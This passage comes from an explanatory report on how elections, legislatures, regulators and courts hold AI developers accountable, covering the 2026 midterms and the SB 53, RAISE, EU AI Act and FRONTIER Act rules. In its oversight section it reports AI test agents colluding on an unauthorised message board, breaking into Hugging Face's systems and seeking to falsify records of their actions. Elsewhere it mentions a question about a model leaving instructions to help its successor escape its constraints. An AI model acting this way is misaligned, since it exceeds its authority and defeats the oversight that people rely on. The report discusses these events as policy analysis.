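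Leading the Future gained little on policy from his defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres, so the district chose between two candidates who wanted AI regulated. The network did not publicly celebrate the result.

Its spending may still have frightened other politicians. A state legislator considering a similar bill may notice mainly that Bores endured months of attacks and lost. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was not put off. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more transparent. He criticised the industry's super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

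### The industry's retreat

After the primaries, both networks mostly kept out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In September, Greg Brockman backed out of giving its network another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

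The industry had good reason to think its support had become a liability. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs. These answers may overstate the effect, since few voters know who paid for an advert, but a candidate's opponent can tell them. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

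Besides public hostility, the network had another reason for concentrating on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future thought money did more in primaries to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI. This is plausible because fewer people follow a primary than a general election, and voters cannot use party labels to choose between two Democrats or two Republicans. A politician who wins a primary in a safe seat will almost certainly enter Congress, and will remember who helped them win.

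For this reason, the networks' success rates are weak evidence of their influence. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future did better mainly because it backed more candidates who were going to win anyway. Outside its safe seats, the results Gage lists by name closely follow party lines.

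| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party seems to have mattered much more to voters than either network's backing. If voters had mainly been choosing candidates for their views on AI, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better than they did. In Florida's 25th district, for example, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat Leading the Future had supported in his primary. The numbers are small, though, and Public First may have chosen Republicans in unusually difficult seats.

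### Did AI decide votes?

Many commentators thought that the backlash against AI had helped the Democrats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape important races, and Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees signs of this in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, went further and said the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

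The main evidence for these claims is an exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted or had voted early. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the issue of data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called it a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters. Both reports probably describe the same finding, because the pollster SSRS conducted the exit polls for a group of news organisations that included the main television networks, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*.

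The 56% looks less impressive beside other answers in the exit poll, in which about nine in ten voters gave corruption or the cost of living one of the same two ratings (CBS News, 2026). Voters could call several issues crucial, so they did not have to choose between them. When pollsters did ask people to choose, few chose AI. The Cato Institute (2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of 11 issues.

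The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres in one question. A voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter who feared human extinction could both answer "crucial" while wanting different things from Congress.

AI may have swayed people who were undecided on everything else, despite its low ranking. The Talking Points Memo article looked for such an effect in its researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposing data centres was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences.

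That makes it less likely that Democrats just happened to dislike data centres more. But the survey can't show whether people opposed data centres before they decided to vote Democratic. Gabriel Lenz's research found that voters readily adopt their party leaders' positions, so some people may have chosen the party first and then adopted its view of data centres. Opponents of data centres may also have been angrier with Trump in ways that a question about party doesn't measure.

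The national swing to the Democrats makes AI's effect even harder to isolate. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026) reports that, compared with 2024, the Democrats' margin improved by 13 points among women, 16 among men, and 21 among both Latinos and Asian Americans. Such a large shift across so many groups suggests a cause that affected nearly everyone. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and Trump was unpopular. In The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, 43% of voters said they were voting to oppose him and 16% to support him. These figures are hard to reconcile with Yao's view. CBS News (2026) attributed the result mainly to the economy and Trump's policies.

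A rough comparison suggests that the national mood may not fully explain Graham's defeat in South Carolina. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. The shifts among men and women imply a national swing of about 14 or 15 points, which would have left her three or four points ahead, yet she lost with 46.5% of the vote. Something specific to the state or the candidates may have cost her several points, possibly her association with data centres. But states never swing by exactly the same amount, and voters may have had other objections to a senator whom Trump had picked for the race.

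The evidence from Ohio points the other way. The Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful Senate campaign, yet 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, about the same as in the country as a whole. His campaign may have changed how people voted on the issue without making more of them care about it, or Ohioans may have cared less than other Americans before it began. Either way, his victory is not good evidence that talking about data centres made them more important to voters.

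AI and the economy were also partly the same issue. Many people opposed data centres because they expected higher bills, so a voter who chose a Democrat because of electricity prices was voting about both, and an exit poll cannot show how much each mattered to her. Exit polls also miss people who did not vote. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) estimates that only 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, while more of Trump's 2024 voters than of Kamala Harris's did not vote. Some of them may have stayed at home because of data centres.

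Researchers could get a better answer by adapting the method that Healy and Malhotra used for disaster spending to test whether Republicans lost more support than usual in counties where a company had recently proposed a data centre. Companies do not choose sites at random, so the best comparison would be with counties that a company had considered but rejected for technical reasons. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that AI probably helped some Democrats in close races, and that the party would very likely have won the House without it.

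### How German parties took up nuclear power

German voters can support a small party without wasting their votes, because any party with at least 5% of the national vote receives a proportional share of seats. The Greens, who grew partly out of the movement against nuclear power, entered the national parliament in 1983. In 1998 they joined a coalition government, which passed a law in 2002 to phase out the country's reactors. Most Germans never voted for the Greens, but the party got its law by bargaining with a larger partner that needed its seats.

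Other parties also had to worry about losing voters to the Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors in 2010 but reversed course after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Later that month, the Greens won enough seats in the state of Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. Electoral pressure can also make a mistaken policy hard to reverse, and the nuclear phase-out probably caused deaths by increasing air pollution.

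American voters who care most about AI have no comparable party, and a new one would probably take votes from whichever large party was closer to its views. These voters therefore have to work through primaries, as Bores's supporters did. Germany has not had an election about AI either. Battiston and colleagues found that AI was not prominent in German party programmes, yet developers who sell there must follow the European Union's AI Act. ynet contrasts that law, imposed from above, with the American fight over campaign money. Voters can evidently get binding rules without making AI an election issue, if another institution has the power and a reason to write them.

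### Whom voters can punish

Voters can remove a legislator who neglects a risk, but not the head of an AI company. The super PAC Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left and said it would return in 2028. Its donors lost money and some allies in Congress, but AI developers kept the right to build what they had been building.

An election affects companies mainly through what the winners do next. Democrats now have the chance to lead congressional committees, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. A committee could make executives explain their conduct under oath, as Carl Levin did with Goldman Sachs in 2010. That would provide the questioning that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but a committee cannot fine a developer or withdraw a model. Either would ordinarily require a new law, which Trump could veto. Overriding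 him would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats had won at least 54 seats by the morning after the election, with two races undecided, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026).

The winners also have a clearer mandate to restrict data centres than to restrict dangerous models. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data centre. Some analysts expect developers to move these projects to other states, where they could train the same models.

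Elections also come slowly. Americans will not choose another Congress until November 2028, and developers will probably release several generations of models before then.

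## How have legislatures and regulators tried to oversee AI?

Legislators and regulators can question and penalise AI developers between elections, even when most voters aren't paying attention. This only works if someone has the job of looking for danger, or if people who notice it have somewhere to report it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, gave these two approaches the names that political scientists still use. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work for signs of wrongdoing, for example by reading its reports and holding routine hearings. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress.

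Because Congress did so little patrolling, many scholars thought it neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. Legislators who patrol spend time on decisions that hurt nobody and still miss some that do. Under an alarm system, the people who complain do much of the monitoring, and legislators can take credit for helping them. Legislators also have a free-rider problem. The political scientist Morris Ogul observed in 1976 that members of Congress collectively wanted more oversight, but each had reasons to leave it to a colleague.

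An alarm is useful only if somebody notices the danger, has a reason to report it and can convince others. When Lupia and McCubbins returned to the subject in *Learning from Oversight* (1994), scholars still disagreed about whether legislators keep any real control over the experts they delegate to. The problem is worse with AI developers, who know far more about their models than most agencies or legislators do.

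People living near a proposed reactor could see it coming, but no similar group is in a position to notice when a company tests a dangerous model on its own computers. Suppose inspectors can examine one new model in 20 before release and always recognise a dangerous one, while outsiders eventually notice 80% of dangerous models, but only after those models have hurt someone. Relying on outsiders is much better if the first harm is small, but inspection is better if the first harm is a catastrophe, because it catches 5% of dangerous models before they are released.

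The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows how little an outsider may see. Models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. An outsider could have detected the break-in, but it took an independent review with access to OpenAI's records to learn that about 1,200 AI agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the reviewers also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

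### Regulatory capture

Inspectors may also come to serve the companies they inspect. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Later writers described gentler forms of influence, such as when a regulator relies on a company for information or hopes to work there. The managers Pepper Culpepper described, who sat on the committees that wrote their own rules, had much the same advantage.

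*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture too readily. The editors want anyone claiming capture to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it, and that deliberate action by the industry caused the shift. They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Abolishing the agency makes sense under strong capture but not under weak capture.

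By this standard, a developer's support for a bill is a reason to read the bill closely, but it does not prove capture, since a sensible rule may suit both the company and the public.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These companies must keep technical documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office, explain their models to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model and protect it against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

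A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps and gives companies between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still follow the Act, but they have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A business that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert.

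Of the laws considered here, the AI Act comes closest to meeting Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, because the Commission can question a company and penalise it. But the Commission has had little time to use its powers. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

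The later delays mainly concern other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It did not propose postponing the duties for general-purpose models.

### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. For the most serious violations,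 the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same limitation. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

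Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four disclosure duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

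Risk assessments under California's *SB 53* cover models that a developer uses only internally. This matters because a company can take risks with a product before selling it, as Richardson-Merrell did when it handed out thalidomide tablets for trials.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Outsiders can't easily judge how far the state has used or prepared to use this power since January 2026, partly because the law exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries, but only from 2027.

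SB 53 partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. Publishing a framework only provides transparency, but incident reports go to a particular office, and the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. However, no official has to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could obey the law by promising very little and keeping that promise.

### New York's RAISE Act

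The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

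New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The laws differ mainly in who receives the reports and how soon. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

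An office that works on AI all year and can write rules is a better forum than an emergency agency with many other jobs. It could, for example, require developers to answer questions that their first reports left open. But few voters will be watching when it writes those rules, and Culpepper thinks low public attention favours business.

In both states, the legislature first passed a bill banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor accepted only a version without that ban. This resembles quiet politics, but low public attention cannot fully explain it, because SB 1047 drew national news coverage. A governor may also have sincerely doubted that anyone could define an unreasonable risk.

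### How large must a penalty be?

The table includes the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier safety bill before Congress in 2026, in the version its sponsors introduced in July.

| Law or bill | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | Usually 15 days | $1 million per violation |
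| New York's RAISE Act | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | A new Commerce Department official | Not given in the sponsors' summary | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model; $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and audit rules |

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance that it pays a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *g* is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model 60 days early without the required report, and has a 50% chance of paying a penalty. The penalty must then exceed $80 million to deter it. California's $1 million penalty is too small unless a court finds more than 80 separate violations.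 The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for a missing report would total $60 million, which is also too little. A European fine on a company with a turnover of $20 billion could reach $600 million, which would deter the violation even if the chance of paying were only 7%.

These are maximum penalties, and courts and regulators often impose less. Developers also care about their reputations, so an official finding that a company hid an incident might hurt it more than the fine, but only if customers and journalists hear about it.

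### The fight over preemption

American developers would prefer one national AI law to 50 state ones, and many of their allies want it to be light. Preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could achieve both. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it. The defeat made people suspicious of even narrow preemption proposals. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the policy analyst Joel Thayer complains that opponents now call any such plan "a gift to big tech" before anyone has discussed what it would do.

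President Trump then tried to bypass Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Alan Butler (2025) argued that an executive order alone cannot stop states from regulating. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws over the following year.

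An order that cannot repeal a state law may still pressure the state into changing it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, according to Butler's group, the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since signing it.

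In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override some state AI laws. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their draft, released in June, would have barred states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. In July they introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk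 transparency, audits and incident reports. The state laws it targets include SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

The elections gave Democrats less reason to accept that compromise. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal rule would replace weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place. For instance, a federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but another state could still require reports within 48 hours. It is less obvious which law is stricter if one has a shorter deadline and the other a larger fine. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

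Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, expects a standoff, because House Democrats will refuse to override state laws broadly and Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that leaves those laws in place. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, and the House at least 259 Democrats. If every Democrat voted for a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators to override a veto and, if every member voted, as many as 31 Republicans in the House.

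The standoff over preemption leaves state laws in force. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. People who want strict rules therefore do fairly well if Congress does nothing about preemption, even though inaction generally helps developers.

### What Washington has done without a new law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The two sides then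 negotiated in private for 18 days.

Neither California nor New York gives its officials this much power over a model. But the order was a poor way to hold Anthropic to account, because the public could not learn what the company had done wrong or judge whether the department had acted fairly. A department that can switch off a model without giving reasons could use that power against a company the president dislikes.

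The administration has otherwise relied mostly on cooperation, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as safety assessments by internal and outside auditors. This approach is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because a company that stops cooperating has broken no law.

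The closest thing to a federal police patrol is a centre in the Commerce Department that tests models and develops standards. President Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's has renamed it twice. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised the centre and funding of $100 million a year for three years. Until Congress passes something similar, an administration can shrink the centre or change its purpose without asking legislators. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes in the centre's leadership and staff have affected its independence.

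Members of Congress have also written letters. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A related letter put 23 questions to OpenAI. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one was about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats were in the minority and could not force anyone to answer.

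On 29 October, Democratic leaders of the House committees responsible for AI asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* advises companies to start an inventory of such incidents. A developer might comply to stay on good terms with the people about to take over the committees, so the request could have some effect before anyone enforces it.

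From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Congress also controls agencies' budgets and can refer matters to government investigators. A report written to meet a 48-hour deadline would probably have missed most of the findings in the OpenAI review, which appeared more than a month after the company disclosed its incident. Developers would therefore need to file a quick warning and then a fuller account.

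### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials powers closer to those of the European Commission. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

| Developer | Main additional duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
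| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an annual audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Give a licensed outside evaluator continuing access to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

SB 53 has no equivalent of the evaluator, who would work outside the company and judge both whether its precautions were good enough and whether it had followed them. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.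 Congress would receive a copy of every order. These rules would have required the department to give written reasons for its June order against Anthropic if it had based the order on catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, a model's precautions are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it looks. If evaluators treated it as simple arithmetic, a model worth $50 billion to the economy could pass with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Few people would accept a nuclear plant with those odds. Evaluators could reasonably give extra weight to irreversible disasters, but the summary includes no instruction to do so.

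The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another weak point. It is ten times higher than Europe's, although Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below it. According to the summary, officials could raise the threshold, but it mentions no power to lower it.

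Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, which could lead to capture, because an evaluator that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The bill would have the Commerce Department license evaluators, and a congressional watchdog would report on their independence every year. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse worries about the opposite problem, that a handful of overbooked evaluators could delay new competitors for months. That worry is closer to Stigler's theory, and the same newsletter notes that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill. But only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI would need a continuing evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators would affect the largest developers first. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, which would remove the evaluators'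 commercial motive but require the government to hire many more experts.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would restrict AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it or shut it off, depending on the threat. Companies would also have to preserve records for investigators, including the model itself, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Rep. Lieu's office. Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence. Some Democrats would also make developers liable for harm.

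None of this is close to becoming law. Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page June draft into 11 bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees at once. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee by September but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". In early December the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas a final bill should contain. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special committee on AI, to protect their own committees' authority.

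### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

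CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to act, and no other federal body could suspend the model.

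In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He thought Anthropic seemed to fear government enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less critical, calling the draft bill "pretty reasonable". He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it gave officials almost no power to write rules and much less power to shut down a model.

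Bullock also saw a respectable reason for those limits, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers. Anthropic had just been through something like this and had an obvious interest in limiting the power that the Commerce Department had used against it in June, but a citizen who distrusts the administration might want the same limit. Involving a judge protects against abuse but causes delay. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, followed by a hearing, seem better suited to a danger that might develop within hours.

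Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to leave states a larger role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. The draft had gone to a few congressional offices, and Anthropic promised these changes only after it leaked. This is some evidence against Anton Leicht's view that experts and industry should settle frontier safety rules before the public takes an interest.

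### The case against these rules

Opponents of state laws say that a patchwork of different requirements will slow down American companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warns that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time. This objection is partly right about AI law in general, because states have passed many different rules on deepfakes, hiring and privacy. It is weaker for frontier safety, where New York copied California's requirements. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will normally meet California's 15-day one, and New York's new office can instead accept reports made under an approved federal rule. Butler also says he has seen no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws.

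Compliance also costs money, but the size thresholds spare small companies most of the expense, and the largest developers can easily afford it. If continuing evaluation cost a company $20 million a year, the total over three years would be $60 million, or 0.6% of the $10 billion in AI development spending at which the FRONTIER Act would require the evaluation. Delay could cost far more than the evaluators' fees, especially if a competitor released a similar model first. A law that applies to all the large developers reduces this problem within one country, since none of them can get ahead by skipping the tests.

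It does not reduce the problem between countries. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft, said the United States should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. Trump went further in September, arguing that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China.

The strength of the argument about China depends on what a rule requires. Publishing a safety framework and reporting break-ins takes up some employees' time but does not stop anyone from training a model, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act can hardly decide a race with China. A 90-day suspension might make a developer lose its lead, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would certainly restrain American companies more than Chinese ones unless China agreed to the same terms. The rules least vulnerable to this argument therefore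 also do the least to stop a dangerous model.

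## What can courts do that voters do not?

People hurt by an AI product can sue under tort law, which lets victims claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the harm. They do not have to wait for legislators to agree on stricter rules, and a court has to deal with a valid claim even if almost nobody else has heard of it.

### One family and a lawyer

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped and the car lost power. Her parents sued General Motors. Their lawyer hired an engineer, who compared her switch with a newer one and found that the company had changed the part without changing its number. Through discovery, the lawyer could question General Motors' engineers about the change. Federal regulators had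 twice considered investigating such cars and decided against it. The company began recalling them in February 2014, and a fund it later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Hardly any voters knew or cared how an ignition switch worked. The lawsuit against General Motors still met Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, because the company had to answer questions in a court that could make it pay damages.

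A bereaved family also has much more reason to act than the citizen in Mancur Olson's theory. It may gain millions of dollars, has a fair chance of winning, and often pays nothing in advance, because many American lawyers work for a share of the damages. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can make small losses worth a lawyer's time too. If ten million people each lose $20, none will sue alone, but a single claim for all of them is worth $200 million. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children proposed such an action in October 2026 over the company's collection of children's data.

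### What a claimant has to show

American federal courts hear claims only from people with standing, which requires that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury or is about to. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It rejected the same claim from the other 6,332, who had only faced the risk that their reports would be sent.

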